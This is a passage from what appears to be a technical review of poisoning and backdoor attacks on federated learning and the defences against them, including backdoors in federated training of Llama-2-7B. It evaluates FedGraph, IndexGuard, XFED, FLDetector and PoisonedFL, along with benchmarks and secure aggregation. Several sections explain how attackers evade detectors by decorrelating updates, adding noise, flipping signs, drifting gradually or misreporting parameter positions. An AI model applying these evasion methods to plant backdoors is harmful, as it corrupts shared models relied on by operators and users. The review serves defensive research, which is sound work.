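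A backdoor planted by a few attackers may look weak after ten rounds but grow stronger with more training. In *IndexGuard*, Dogani, İşler and Laoutaris (2026) ran a backdoor attack on Llama-2-7B with two malicious clients out of ten, each poisoning only 5% of its data. Without a defence, attack success approached 100% within 30 rounds. Chen and colleagues' two attackers averaged 15.9% attack success, apparently after ten rounds. The two experiments also used different tasks and triggers, which could explain some of the gap.

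Attackers can get around FedGraph more directly by keeping their number the same and making their updates less alike. Chen and colleagues did not test this, although they say the defence detects similarity between attackers. In the ten-update example, attackers who keep *a* just under 0.77 stay below the 0.8 threshold and still move the model by 0.23 per round, compared with 0.30 for identical updates. FoolsGold would limit them to 0.18 in a single round.

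This is harder to prevent because the thresholds that work best against attackers who take no precautions also allow the most drift by attackers who do. In Chen and colleagues' tests, FedGraph flagged 85.0% of attackers at a threshold of 0.7, 95.5% at 0.8 and 96.0% at 0.9, and it flagged fewer benign clients at the higher settings. But in the example, a threshold of 0.9 would allow a drift of 0.27, compared with 0.19 at a threshold of 0.7.

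These numbers depend on the assumption that a backdoor can survive when each attacker adds a private component to its update. In a language model, the private components might interfere with the backdoor or damage ordinary answers, which could hinder the attack more than the geometry suggests.

Dogani and colleagues come closest to testing such attackers. Their defence, IndexGuard, also looks for clients that are too similar. Each client reports only the positions of its largest parameter changes, and the server calculates what share of these positions each pair of clients has in common. It then clusters the clients and flags a minority group whose members overlap unusually strongly. Because the server never receives individual clients' update values, the method is compatible with secure aggregation.

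In one test with 30 clients, the nine attackers shared between 28% and 41% of their positions with each other, and benign clients shared between 24% and 33%. These ranges overlap, so no threshold applied to single pairs could separate attackers from benign clients. IndexGuard compares average overlap within groups, which combines weak evidence from many pairs, much as the eigenvalue test does. It classified at least 98% of clients correctly in its main tests. FedGraph's threshold discards this kind of weak evidence before clustering starts.

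Dogani and colleagues then gave the attackers different triggers, which makes their updates less similar. With three attackers among ten clients, a shared trigger reached a success rate of almost 99% by the ninth round, while three different triggers averaged only 33% after ten rounds. This is evidence that the dilemma Chen and colleagues describe applies to attackers who pursue separate goals, but it is weaker evidence about attackers who share one trigger and vary only the rest of their updates.

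IndexGuard also needed a different rule to detect the mixed attacks. It had to flag groups that overlapped little with the majority as well as groups that overlapped strongly among themselves. With this change, it classified 90% to 100% of clients correctly, depending on the combination of triggers.

Attackers can also lie about which parameters changed most. When they reported mostly harmless positions, IndexGuard's AUC fell to 0.55. AUC is the probability that a defence ranks a random malicious client as more suspicious than a random benign one, so 0.5 is no better than chance. Without a defence, attack success was 55.1% in this case and 82.4% when the attackers reported more of their true positions. Dogani and colleagues interpret this as another trade-off between stealth and strength, but the difference is puzzling because a false report alone should not change the update a client sends.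 They propose cryptographic proofs that would force clients to report truthfully. FedGraph calculates its cosines from the updates themselves, so these false reports do not threaten it.

### Poison spread across honest clients

FedGraph and IndexGuard both assume that a minority of clients supply the poison. *ProtegoFed* (Zhao, Hu and colleagues, 2026) studied a case in which outsiders plant poisoned examples in public or crowdsourced data that honest clients then collect. The researchers divided question-answering data among 25 honest clients and poisoned a tenth of each client's examples. Every update then carried some of the same backdoor, so the server had no malicious group to find. Under the FreqFed defence, the attack success rate was above 90% in 13 of 16 combinations of dataset and attack. The tests did not include FedGraph, but its similarity graph would have no clean updates to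 separate from the poisoned ones.

Their defence, ProtegoFed, therefore looks for poisoned examples on the clients before training starts. Each client computes the gradient for each of its examples, transforms the gradients with the discrete cosine transform and clusters them. It sends the centre of its largest cluster to the server. The server clusters these centres, averages those in the largest group and sends the average back. Each client then repeats its clustering with this average included and trains only on the examples grouped with it.

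This exchange helps clients whose data are mostly poisoned, because their largest cluster would otherwise be the poisoned one. In tests with 25 clients, ProtegoFed found 92% to 100% of the poisoned examples and reduced attack success to zero in all 16 combinations. But it relies on each client to filter its own data, and a malicious client could skip that step. Zhao and colleagues therefore recommend combining ProtegoFed with a defence that screens updates on the server.

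## XFED: malicious clients that do not coordinate

FoolsGold and FedGraph both look for malicious clients whose updates are too similar. In *XFED*, published in April 2026, Mouri, Ridowan and Adnan study attackers who never communicate with one another. If such attackers send dissimilar updates, a defence that looks for excessive similarity will find none.

### What counts as non-collusive

Mouri and colleagues think coordinating malicious clients is impractical at scale. An attacker controlling 20% of a federation of a million phones would have to send commands to 200,000 devices, and firewalls could detect the traffic. They instead imagine malware that spreads to the devices and then acts independently on each one.

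XFED calls an attack non-collusive if no malicious client shares information with another, or with an outside controller, while preparing its update. Each malicious client knows its own data, its training code and the shared models the server has sent it, but not the server's defence or any other client's update.

This definition rules out messages between attackers but allows similar updates. Its formal version ignores what the clients already knew, including the malware's code and the shared models they have received. Two clients with the same code and models can therefore behave very similarly without exchanging anything.

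XFED is an untargeted attack in which each malicious client trains honestly, then pushes its update in the direction opposite to the one it computed. Min-Max attackers compare honest updates to determine how far they can push their own. An XFED client cannot see those updates, so it estimates a safe distance from how far the shared model moved in earlier rounds.

### Which defences held

Mouri and colleagues made 20% of clients malicious in their main tests. They used four image datasets, a set of shopping records called Purchase, and HAR, a set of smartphone motion readings. The smaller federations had 30 to 200 clients, all of whom took part in every round. Two larger ones had 10,000 and 50,000 clients, and the server picked 1% of them at random each round. Only HAR was non-IID in these tests. The table shows how many percentage points of accuracy each defence lost to the variant of XFED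 that usually did more damage:

| Defence | MNIST, 100 clients | Purchase, 100 clients | CIFAR-10, 50 clients | HAR, 30 clients | EMNIST, 50,000 clients |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain average | 81.4 | 67.5 | 76.5 | 60.1 | 60.9 |
| Median | 12.2 | 36.3 | 26.1 | 12.2 | 14.4 |
| Trimmed mean | 15.2 | 43.4 | 51.2 | 15.5 | 21.1 |
| Multi-Krum | 12.5 | 17.5 | 21.9 | 10.5 | 15.6 |
| FLAME | 79.2 | 52.9 | 67.5 | 56.2 | 68.0 |
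| FreqFed | 80.9 | 68.3 | 29.9 | 51.3 | 66.3 |
| FoolsGold | 36.1 | 56.0 | 53.6 | 6.8 | 10.1 |
| FLTrust | 7.4 | 8.8 | 8.8 | 1.8 | 1.8 |

FLTrust resisted XFED in all nine combinations of dataset, network and federation size, losing at most 8.8 points of accuracy. It gives no weight to updates that point away from its trusted update, so it is well suited to stopping an attack that pushes the model backwards. As in its original tests, it needed representative trusted data. When 90% of the trusted Purchase examples came from one class, accuracy without an attack fell from 73.9% to 60.2%, and the accuracy lost to XFED rose from 8.8 to 17.1 points.

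For servers without trusted data, Mouri and colleagues recommend Multi-Krum if fewer than 20% of clients are malicious. It may be a poor substitute in a large federation, since it lost 40.2 points on Purchase with 10,000 clients, 20% of them malicious.

The results for FLAME and FreqFed are harder to use because the paper's descriptions of these defences do not match the published versions. Mouri and colleagues describe FLAME as dropping updates that are too far from the shared model, and FreqFed as counting how often each client changes each parameter. If they tested these versions, the heavy losses are weak evidence about the original defences.

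### Whether separate attackers still agree

Mouri and colleagues do not report how similar the malicious updates were to one another. The attackers share a goal, a program and a starting model, and any of these could align their updates. The degree of alignment depends on what each client reverses, which the paper does not make clear.

Suppose each malicious client reverses its own update. In the ten-update example, an attacker would send −(g + uᵢ), where uᵢ is the deviation caused by its own data. If every client's deviation is at right angles to all the others, two attackers have a cosine of 0.5, the same as two benign clients. FoolsGold would give all ten clients full weight, and FedGraph would draw no edges. A server that had g would catch the attackers easily, because their cosine with g is −0.707.

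Read literally, however, the paper's formulas reverse the client's complete model, which pulls every parameter towards zero. All clients start the round from the same model, and one round of training usually changes it only slightly, so every attacker would pull in nearly the same direction. Suppose each attacker adds to its honest update a shared pull that is three times as long as g and at right angles to everything else. The updates of two attackers then have a cosine similarity of 0.91, and both FoolsGold and FedGraph would remove them, even though the attackers never communicated.

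FoolsGold's results fit the first account in some tests and the second in others. On MNIST, FoolsGold lost 36.1 points to XFED but at most 4.5 to each of five coordinated attacks. Those attacks send identical or nearly identical updates, so the gap suggests that XFED's malicious updates were less alike. But when clients trained a larger network on Fashion-MNIST, a plain average lost 55.3 points to XFED and FoolsGold lost only 4.7, which suggests that FoolsGold did detect similar updates there. Over the nine combinations, FoolsGold lost between 4 and 11 points in six and between 36 and 56 in three. On MNIST, it did badly against a few attackers, better against more, and badly again when their share was highest.

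Mouri and colleagues did not test FedGraph. If the data are IID, honest updates may be similar enough to form one large connected group, and FedGraph could then remove reversed updates because they fall outside it. If honest updates are scattered, FedGraph would have to rely on agreement among the attackers, which the XFED results do not guarantee.

### Comparing a client with its own past

A server can also check whether each client's behaviour is consistent over time. This does not require attackers to resemble each other. Zhang, Cao and colleagues (2022), in *FLDetector*, introduced a well-known method of this kind:

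1. The server predicts each client's next update. It takes the client's previous update and adds a correction for how the shared model has moved since, using recent rounds to estimate how updates change as the model moves.
2. It measures the distance between the prediction and the update it receives, scales the distances so that rounds are comparable, and averages them over recent rounds to get a suspicion score.
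3. It checks whether the scores form more than one group. If they do, it splits the clients into two groups and flags the one with the higher average score.
4. It removes the flagged clients and restarts training.

In a model with one parameter, suppose an honest client's last update was 1.0. The server estimates that the model's movement should reduce the next update by 0.1, so it predicts 0.9, and the client sends about 0.9. A client that reverses its honest updates sent −1.0 last time and sends −0.9 now. The server applies the same correction and predicts −1.1, so its prediction is off by 0.2. Under simplifying assumptions, Zhang, Cao and colleagues prove that clients who reverse their updates have higher expected scores than honest clients.

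In experiments on three benchmark datasets, FLDetector accurately detected the malicious clients in several attacks that were then state of the art. After removing these clients, the server could train accurate models with existing robust rules. The proof suggests that FLDetector might also detect XFED if each client reverses its own update, but Mouri and colleagues did not include FLDetector in their tests.

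### Attackers who are more consistent than honest clients

FLDetector relies on malicious clients being less predictable than honest ones, but an attacker can choose to send very predictable updates. In the one-parameter example, a client that sends 1.0 every round, regardless of how the model changes, misses the prediction by only 0.1. Honest updates also vary with the random choice of training examples. If that variation has a standard deviation of 0.3, an honest client typically misses by √2 × 0.3 ≈ 0.42, because both its last update and its new one are noisy, and so it looks more suspicious than the attacker.

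In *Model Poisoning Attacks to Federated Learning via Multi-Round Consistency* (2024, presented at CVPR 2025), Xie, Fang and Gong tested FLDetector, which Gong had worked on, against such an attack, PoisonedFL. Its malicious clients randomly choose whether to increase or decrease each parameter and keep to that choice throughout training. They see only the shared models, and they make smaller changes when the shared model stops moving in the directions they chose.

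Xie and colleagues used 1,200 honest clients and 240 fake ones. FLDetector examined all of them for 300 rounds, and the server then removed the clients it had flagged and trained a new model with the coordinate-wise median. The table compares the final error rates, in percent, with those of the median alone:

| Attack | Median, MNIST | FLDetector and median, MNIST | Median, CIFAR-10 | FLDetector and median, CIFAR-10 |
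|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4.7 | 4.7 | 34.5 | 34.5 |
| Fang and colleagues' attack | 8.4 | 4.7 | 52.0 | 34.5 |
| A Little Is Enough | 4.3 | 6.7 | 34.3 | 37.8 |
| Min-Max | 8.5 | 95.2 | 54.6 | 90.0 |
| Min-Sum | 6.3 | 99.7 | 46.0 | 90.0 |
| PoisonedFL | 86.5 | 90.0 | 90.0 | 90.0 |

FLDetector fully removed the effect of Fang and colleagues' attack. But it classified every malicious client in the PoisonedFL attack as benign on all five datasets that Xie and colleagues used.

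Adding FLDetector made the results far worse under Min-Max and Min-Sum. Xie and colleagues do not explain this, but the most likely reason is that FLDetector removed honest clients, leaving the attackers as a larger share of the remaining clients. Both attacks build their updates from an average of honest ones, and averaging cancels much of the noise that makes a single honest client hard to predict.

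### Adding up updates before comparing them

A similarity graph from one round shows which clients agree in that round. Repeating the comparison over several rounds can show whether they agree more often than chance would explain. Suppose two unrelated clients have a 5% chance of sharing an edge in any round, independently of other rounds. The chance that they share one in at least eight of ten rounds is less than two in a billion. However, honest clients with similar data can also agree every round, so repeated agreement does not prove that clients are malicious.

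Xie and colleagues designed two detectors that use client updates from several rounds. One counts how often the signs in a client's updates flip between rounds and flags clients whose signs flip too rarely. The other measures how close each client's update is to its nearest neighbours in each round and adds up the results. Both detectors caught the basic version of PoisonedFL on CIFAR-10. The attackers evaded the first by reversing a small random share of their signs each round, and the second by adding separate noise to each client's update. With these changes, the attack still reduced the model to roughly random guessing.

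The second detector compares clients' updates within each round and then adds up the results, so fresh noise makes the attackers look different from each other every time. A server could instead add up each client's updates across rounds before comparing them, as FoolsGold does. The part that the attackers' updates share then grows faster than the noise.

The comparison in *XFED* gives some support to this approach. Without a defence, PoisonedFL reduced accuracy by 43 to 84 points, but FoolsGold limited the loss to at most 10.6 points. The attackers apparently did not add noise to evade FoolsGold, so the comparison does not test that harder case.

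### Client sampling, honest change and slow attacks

All of these methods need enough updates from the same clients. In the 10,000-client XFED test, the server picked 100 clients in each of 500 rounds. Each client took part five times on average, and any two clients had only about a 5% chance of ever being picked for the same round. FLDetector would often have to predict a client's update from one sent a hundred rounds earlier. Xie and colleagues avoided this problem by running FLDetector with every client in every round, although they ran the other defences with only a tenth of the clients per round.

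Missed rounds can also make honest behaviour look suspicious. *On the Detectability of Active Gradient Inversion Attacks in Federated Learning* (2025) studies clients that check for a dishonest server, and warns that a detector could mistake the change a client sees after missing rounds for manipulation. Its detectors still worked well when 30% of clients took part in each round. *PoiSAFL* examines systems in which the server does not wait for slow clients, which makes honest models less consistent with one another and attackers harder to detect.

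Comparing a client's updates with its own past updates should in principle be fairer to clients with unusual data, as long as their updates are predictable. But *Tracing Back the Malicious Clients in Poisoning Attacks to Federated Learning* (2024) found that FLDetector often failed to identify malicious clients accurately, and attributed the weakness of such defences to non-IID data. One possible reason is that FLDetector estimates a single correction for all clients, which may fit unusual clients badly. *Toward Malicious Clients Detection in Federated Learning* (2025) reports that existing detectors often flag benign clients in complex settings, especially when targeted and untargeted attacks occur together.

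Honest clients' data can also change. A hospital's patients differ during a flu epidemic, and a phone's owner may start writing in another language. In both cases, FLDetector would detect a sudden break with the past. An attacker can avoid such a break by making changes gradually. If a malicious client increases its harmful push by 0.01 per round, the push reaches 1 after 100 rounds, but each step is much smaller than the honest mismatch of 0.42 in the earlier example. Some attackers may not want a dramatic effect. *Performance Guaranteed Poisoning Attacks in Federated Learning* (2025) describes an attack that aims for a chosen, subtle amount of damage.

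A longer memory helps against gradual change, but it also counts old behaviour against honest clients whose data have changed. *Long-Short History Of Gradients is All You Need* (Gupta, 2022) uses short and long histories to separate malicious clients from unreliable ones. *FLARE* (2025) gives each client a reputation that fades over time, and reports that this is part of why it resists clients that change their behaviour between rounds. Its main comparison covers seven other methods but not FLDetector.

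The length of an experiment also affects how dangerous a slow attack appears. On MNIST, Xie and colleagues trained for 6,000 rounds, and PoisonedFL raised FLTrust's error rate from 3.4% to 88.7%. Mouri and colleagues trained for 275 rounds, and the same attack raised FLTrust's error rate by only 7.2 points. The two tests also used different networks and data splits, but an attack that builds up gradually has far less time to do harm in 275 rounds.

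## Tests under realistic conditions: benchmarks and deployed systems

Researchers who propose an attack or defence also choose how to test it, which makes results hard to compare across papers. For their *SoK* benchmark, Zhang and colleagues ran 15 attacks against 17 defences under common conditions. They used MNIST and CIFAR-10, IID and non-IID data, and two training schemes, for a total of 2,040 combinations. Clients sent an update after a single training step in one scheme and after longer training in the other. Every client took part in every round, and attackers apparently made up 48% of clients in some tests and 20% in others.

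The figures in the table are percentages averaged over attacks, training schemes and data splits. The first two columns of figures give accuracy under model poisoning, and the last two give the success rate of backdoors and other targeted attacks. Without an attack, accuracy averaged 95.1% on MNIST and 71.2% on CIFAR-10.

| Defence | Accuracy, MNIST | Accuracy, CIFAR-10 | Attack success, MNIST | Attack success, CIFAR-10 |
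|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain average | 62.4 | 57.2 | 76.7 | 57.9 |
| Krum | 58.4 | 60.2 | 29.1 | 9.0 |
| Multi-Krum | 57.2 | 64.6 | 32.5 | 8.6 |
| Bulyan | 56.4 | 63.0 | 27.8 | 11.3 |
| Median | 72.5 | 68.8 | 42.4 | 54.5 |
| Centred clipping | 66.8 | 61.9 | 74.1 | 59.8 |
| Shejwalkar and Houmansadr's variance filter | 83.3 | 69.8 | 53.2 | 17.6 |
| FoolsGold | 70.3 | – | 47.9 | – |
| FLTrust | 92.0 | 72.0 | 18.8 | 46.3 |
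| FLAME | 76.6 | 67.4 | 22.2 | 17.9 |

FLTrust performed best against model poisoning on both MNIST and CIFAR-10, but nearly half of the targeted attacks on CIFAR-10 succeeded against it. Krum and related methods stopped most targeted attacks on CIFAR-10 but did worse than plain averaging under model poisoning on MNIST. FoolsGold has no CIFAR-10 results because it failed to run with its chosen settings.

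Some of these failures occurred with more attackers than the defences are proven to tolerate. With 50 clients, Krum's theorem covers up to 23 attackers and Bulyan's up to 11, but a 48% share is 24. When Zhang and colleagues raised the attackers' share on MNIST from 10% to 48%, accuracy fell by about 35% under Krum and 20% under FLAME, but by only about 1% under FLTrust and the variance filter.

Crude attacks did surprisingly well. On CIFAR-10, random noise cut accuracy to 50.3% on average across the defences, while A Little Is Enough left it at 70.1%, almost the level without an attack. Zhang and colleagues attribute the weaker result to the attack's formula, which produced too small a shift on that dataset. Averaging across defences also makes crude attacks look stronger, because the average includes defences that cannot stop them.

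### The effect of non-IID data

Skewed data changed the ranking of the attacks. These are the average accuracies across all defences on MNIST when clients sent an update after every step:

| Attack | IID | Non-IID |
|---|---|---|
| None | 96.9 | 93.7 |
| Random noise | 58.0 | 66.2 |
| A Little Is Enough | 88.7 | 31.6 |
| Min-Max | 87.2 | 27.6 |
| Min-Sum | 87.9 | 26.0 |

The spread of honest updates sets the limits for all of the last three attacks, and skewed data widen that spread. In the same tests, FLAME's accuracy under model poisoning fell from 94.4% with IID data to 55.0% with non-IID data, and Krum's fell from 70.4% to 45.5%. The accuracy of FLTrust, which relies on trusted data, fell only from 95.4% to 88.3%.

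The damage was smaller when clients trained for longer between updates. Multi-Krum then lost only about two points on CIFAR-10 because of the skew. Even so, Zhang and colleagues conclude that almost no defence is robust on non-IID data.

The benchmark supports the geometric argument that screening by distance or cosine similarity fails more often when honest clients differ. It provides little evidence about graph-based attacks, which it did not include, or about language models. It also leaves out the random selection of clients in each round. *BackFed* (2025), a backdoor benchmark, found that realistic client participation reveals failures in recent defences that other tests miss, although older methods still suffice under some conditions.

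### How many clients an attacker can control

In *Back to the Drawing Board* (2021), Shejwalkar, Houmansadr and colleagues argued that it makes no sense to assume attackers control 20% to 50% of the clients in a service that runs on phones, as papers on untargeted attacks usually do. Google's keyboard has about a billion installations, so an attacker would need 250 million phones to control a quarter of them. The attacker would have to buy phones at about $25 each and break their protections, or rent or build a network of hacked phones, and then keep the malicious code working as the app changed. Someone with that much access could make money more directly through bank fraud or stolen passwords.

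Surveys and discussions among specialists put the realistic share of compromised clients at no more than 0.1% for attackers who poison data and 0.01% for those who craft updates. These figures are estimates because nobody has measured the share in a deployed system.

Random selection weakens such a small group further. If a server picks 50 of 34,000 clients per round, it would select an attacker about once in 200 rounds when attackers make up 0.01% of clients, compared with an average of ten attackers per round when they make up 20%.

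Shejwalkar and colleagues tested plain averaging on FEMNIST, a set of handwritten characters divided among 34,000 simulated clients. Their introduction reports that accuracy fell from 83.4% to 73.4% when 0.01% of clients sent crafted updates, but their results section gives the loss as about two points. They also measured the highest accuracy the model reached in any round, so a collapse in round 300 would not lower a score set in round 299. An operator who tests the model every round could restore the earlier version, but the result doesn't show that training survives the attack.

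The evidence for simple defences is stronger. With Multi-Krum, the trimmed mean or a fixed cap on the length of each update, no attack with a realistic share of malicious clients lowered accuracy by more than a point on any of three datasets. Over 5,000 rounds with 0.1% of clients crafting malicious updates, accuracy did not fall with Multi-Krum or the trimmed mean, and fell by less than five points with the cap. The cap doesn't require comparing clients, whereas Multi-Krum would have to compare 12.5 million pairs in a round with 5,000 clients.

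All of this concerns untargeted attacks, but backdoors can succeed with fewer clients. In Bagdasaryan and colleagues' word-prediction test, 8 attackers, 0.01% of the participants, planted a backdoor.

Shejwalkar and colleagues also assumed that the service blocks fake accounts. *Fake or Compromised?* (2024) drops that assumption and puts the cost of a fake client at about $1. An attacker who spent $850 to add 850 fake clients to 3,400 honest ones controlled 20% of all clients and lowered accuracy by 7.5 points, even though the server capped the length of updates. With 1,458 fake clients, or 30% of the total, accuracy fell by 17.0 points. At the same price, controlling 20% of the clients in a service with a billion honest ones would cost $250 million, so fake clients mainly threaten smaller services that don't verify devices.

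Other researchers accepted the criticism and changed their tests. *BadSampler* (2024) tests a new poisoning attack within the realistic ranges. In *Decoding FL Defenses* (2025), Khan, Shejwalkar and colleagues reviewed 50 papers on defences. About half used IID data, around 40% relied on simple attacks, and only 24% tested a large federation of devices. In their own test on Stack Overflow posts, with 342,477 users as clients, an untargeted attack had no effect on a plain average. Two of these researchers also wrote *Back to the Drawing Board*, so this is not fully independent support.

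*Unveiling the Security Risks of Federated Learning in the Wild* (Chen, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) tested attacks on a system of 100 clients, of which 1% to 10% were malicious, with ten clients picked at random each round. Several attacks that look strong in idealised tests became unstable or reduced the model's ordinary accuracy enough to be noticeable. The server used a plain average with no defence, so the results show that the attacks are weaker than reported, but they don't show how well screening works.

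They understate the chance of an attack lasting five rounds in a row. Their figure of one in 100,000 is the chance that the server picks one particular client in all five rounds. With ten attackers among 100 clients, the server picks at least one attacker in about 67% of rounds, and does so in all five rounds about 13% of the time.

### When a plain average is more robust

A client with poisoned labels follows the training procedure correctly but uses mislabelled data, which limits the harm it can do. Peng, Li and colleagues (2024) proved in *Mean Aggregator is More Robust than Robust Aggregators under Label Poisoning Attacks* that a plain average can outperform robust aggregation rules against this kind of attack if clients' data differ enough.

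Let ξ be the greatest distance between an honest client's gradient and the honest average, and let A be the greatest such distance for a poisoned client. If a share δ of the clients has poisoned labels, the plain average is off by at most

δ A

The corresponding limit for a robust rule is

ρ ξ

where ρ depends on the rule. It is of the order of δ/(1 − 2δ) for the trimmed mean and √δ for centred clipping. This error comes from differences between honest clients, which a robust rule partly treats as attacks. With very skewed data, A and ξ are of similar size. At δ = 0.1, ignoring constant factors, the limits are then 0.1ξ for the plain average, 0.125ξ for the trimmed mean and 0.32ξ for centred clipping. Peng and colleagues also proved a lower bound, which shows that no rule can improve on the plain average here by more than a constant factor. Their experiments used 10% poisoned clients, a hundred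 times the share in *Back to the Drawing Board*.

In 2026, Peng, Li and colleagues extended the result to networks without a server in *Topology-Independent Robustness of the Weighted Mean under Label Poisoning Attacks*. Each participant combines its own model with those of its neighbours, using weights that give every participant the same total influence over the network. With sufficiently different data, this weighted mean can beat robust rules in three situations in particular:

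- The share of poisoned participants in the whole network is smaller than the share around the worst-placed honest participant.
- The honest participants no longer form one connected network once the poisoned ones are removed.
- Honest participants have few connections to each other, and at least one has a high share of poisoned neighbours.

As an example of the first situation, suppose one of ten participants is poisoned. The poisoned share is 10% overall, but if an honest participant's only neighbours are the poisoned one and one other honest one, the local share is a third, counting the participant itself. A robust rule has to tolerate that third, while the error of the weighted mean depends on the overall 10%.

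In an experiment by Peng and colleagues, ten participants each held images of a single MNIST digit, and one of them relabelled every digit b as 9 − b. The weighted mean worked well on both networks they tried, but five robust rules fell well behind it on the fan-shaped one. With data this skewed, a rule that discards an unusual participant may discard the only examples of a digit.

The proof holds only if A is bounded. A client that crafts its update can make A as large as it wants, so the result doesn't justify using a plain average without a defense against model poisoning.

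### Encrypted channels

Some attackers need to read honest clients' updates, and those in the 2023 graph attack overhear them by radio. If the connection between each client and the server is encrypted, like the one between a browser and a bank, an eavesdropper can't read the updates but can still learn something about their size and timing. To read them, the attacker would have to break the encryption or take over the server or the honest devices.

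Encryption does not stop malicious clients from sharing updates with one another or reading the shared model. If the server uses a plain average and the attackers know the averaging weights, they can subtract the old model from the new one, remove their own contributions and recover the sum of the honest updates. That sum helps them estimate the honest average for an attack such as A Little Is Enough. But they get only one such vector per round, after the round has ended. It doesn't show how individual honest clients relate to one another in that round, which they would need to know to build a similarity graph.

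Chen, Zhao and colleagues think that an attacker's access to honest updates is unrealistic for a different reason. The attacker would have to wait for the slowest honest client, compute a malicious update and send it before the server closes the round. In their tests, malicious clients could therefore use only information from one another.

### Secure aggregation

Encrypted channels hide updates from outsiders but not from the server, and an update can reveal something about a client's data. Secure aggregation hides individual updates from the server too.

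In a common form, every two clients agree on a secret random number for each parameter. One adds it to its update and the other subtracts it. Suppose clients A, B and C have the updates 4, 1 and −2 for one parameter. A and B share the number 50, A and C share 20, and B and C share 7:

| Client | Calculation | What the server receives |
|---|---|---|
| A | 4 + 50 + 20 | 74 |
| B | 1 − 50 + 7 | −42 |
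| C | −2 − 20 − 7 | −29 |
| Sum | | 3 |

The secret numbers cancel, leaving 3, the true sum of 4, 1 and −2. Practical protocols use secret numbers that make each masked value look completely random, and they let the remaining clients help remove the masks of any client that drops out.

In the ten-update example, the server would receive only the sum 10g + 3v + (u₁ + … + u₇). It could not compute distances or cosines or check the length of an update, so it could not run Krum, FoolsGold, FLTrust, FLAME or FedGraph. Clients could cap the length of their own updates before masking them, but a malicious client would skip that step. *Advances and Open Problems in Federated Learning* (2019) described this tension between privacy and robustness.

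Researchers have tried several ways to check client updates while keeping them hidden. For example, a client can attach a cryptographic proof that the norm of its update is below a given limit. This enforces the cap that worked well in *Back to the Drawing Board*, but the server still can't tell from the proof whether several clients sent similar updates.

Another approach uses two servers. Each client splits its update into two random-looking parts that add up to the original and sends one to each server. If the servers do not collude, they can calculate distances or cosines together without either having access to a complete update. This preserves the information that a joint test needs but requires more computation and communication.

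The server can also divide clients into groups, learn only each group's sum and screen the groups. *DSFL* (2025) combines grouping with the use of two servers. Grouping works best when attackers are rare. In groups of five, 95% of groups are free of attackers if 1% of clients are malicious, but only 17% are if 30% of clients are malicious. Averaging within groups also hides the similarity between attackers in different groups. Suppose two groups each contain one attacker with the deviation v and four honest clients whose deviations are the same length as v and at right angles to everything else. The cosine between the groups' average deviations is 0.2, although the cosine between the two attackers' deviations is 1.

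*Privacy-Preserving Federated Learning Scheme with Mitigating Model Poisoning Attacks* (2025) examines vulnerabilities in one of these schemes and proposes countermeasures.

Few platforms offer much protection against poisoning. Chen, Zhao and colleagues list 14 platforms for running or simulating federated learning. Seven support secure aggregation, and three include Krum or Bulyan. Two platforms, from IBM and the Flower project, offer both secure aggregation and at least one of these rules, but a server that sees only the sum of client updates, as it does under secure aggregation, cannot run either rule in its published form.

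### Phones and institutions

The same defence faces very different problems in a federation of phones and in one of banks or hospitals. A federation of phones can have thousands to billions of clients, and the server picks a small fraction of them each round. A federation of banks or hospitals has between two and about a hundred, and usually all of them take part in every round.

When the clients are phones, a realistic attack would rarely have two malicious clients in the same round. If 0.1% of clients are malicious and the server picks 50 per round, it picks two or more attackers together only about once in 800 rounds. A similarity graph of one round would almost never contain a malicious pair for FedGraph to detect, but attackers would also gain little from coordinating their updates within a round.

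Comparing clients over time is no easier. Khan and colleagues picked 50 of the 342,477 Stack Overflow users in each of 1,500 rounds, so the average user took part 0.2 times. They conclude that FLDetector, which relies on such comparisons, does not work in federations of this kind.

Random selection can also produce a round with too many malicious clients. If 20% of clients are malicious and the server picks ten, at least half of those picked are malicious in about 3% of rounds. With 50 clients per round, the chance falls to about two in a million. *Byzantine-Robust Federated Learning* (2024) derives a condition on how many clients the server must pick for robust averaging to work, which begins to answer a question Shejwalkar and colleagues left open.

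In a federation of institutions, a few attackers can make up a large share of the clients, since one hospital out of five is already 20%. The two attackers among seven clients in the language-model papers would be implausible for phones but could represent two institutions. Shejwalkar and colleagues consider even this unlikely because the members sign contracts, employ professional security staff and face legal consequences. They therefore tested only poisoned data from the institutions' own customers, which had no effect even with plain averaging. Their argument that institutions are unlikely to send crafted updates depends on incentives, and a dishonest employee or a long-term intruder could still send them despite a contract.

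If an institution does turn malicious, screening may offer little protection. *Hammer and Anvil* (2025) tested seven defences on CIFAR-10 with 20 clients, against attackers who knew the defence and had full information about the training. One or two malicious clients were enough to get a backdoor past most of the defences, and four defeated the most resistant one. Attackers with this much knowledge are a worst case, but screening that looks for agreement between attackers cannot catch one who acts alone.

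In vertical federated learning, institutions hold different information about the same people, as a bank and a shop with shared customers do. *Understanding Backdoor Vulnerabilities in Vertical Federated Learning* (2026) found both attacks and defences in this setting far less practical than earlier papers had reported. The defences gave only marginal protection against several colluding attackers, and when the attackers aimed at different classes, a defence could make the attacks more successful.
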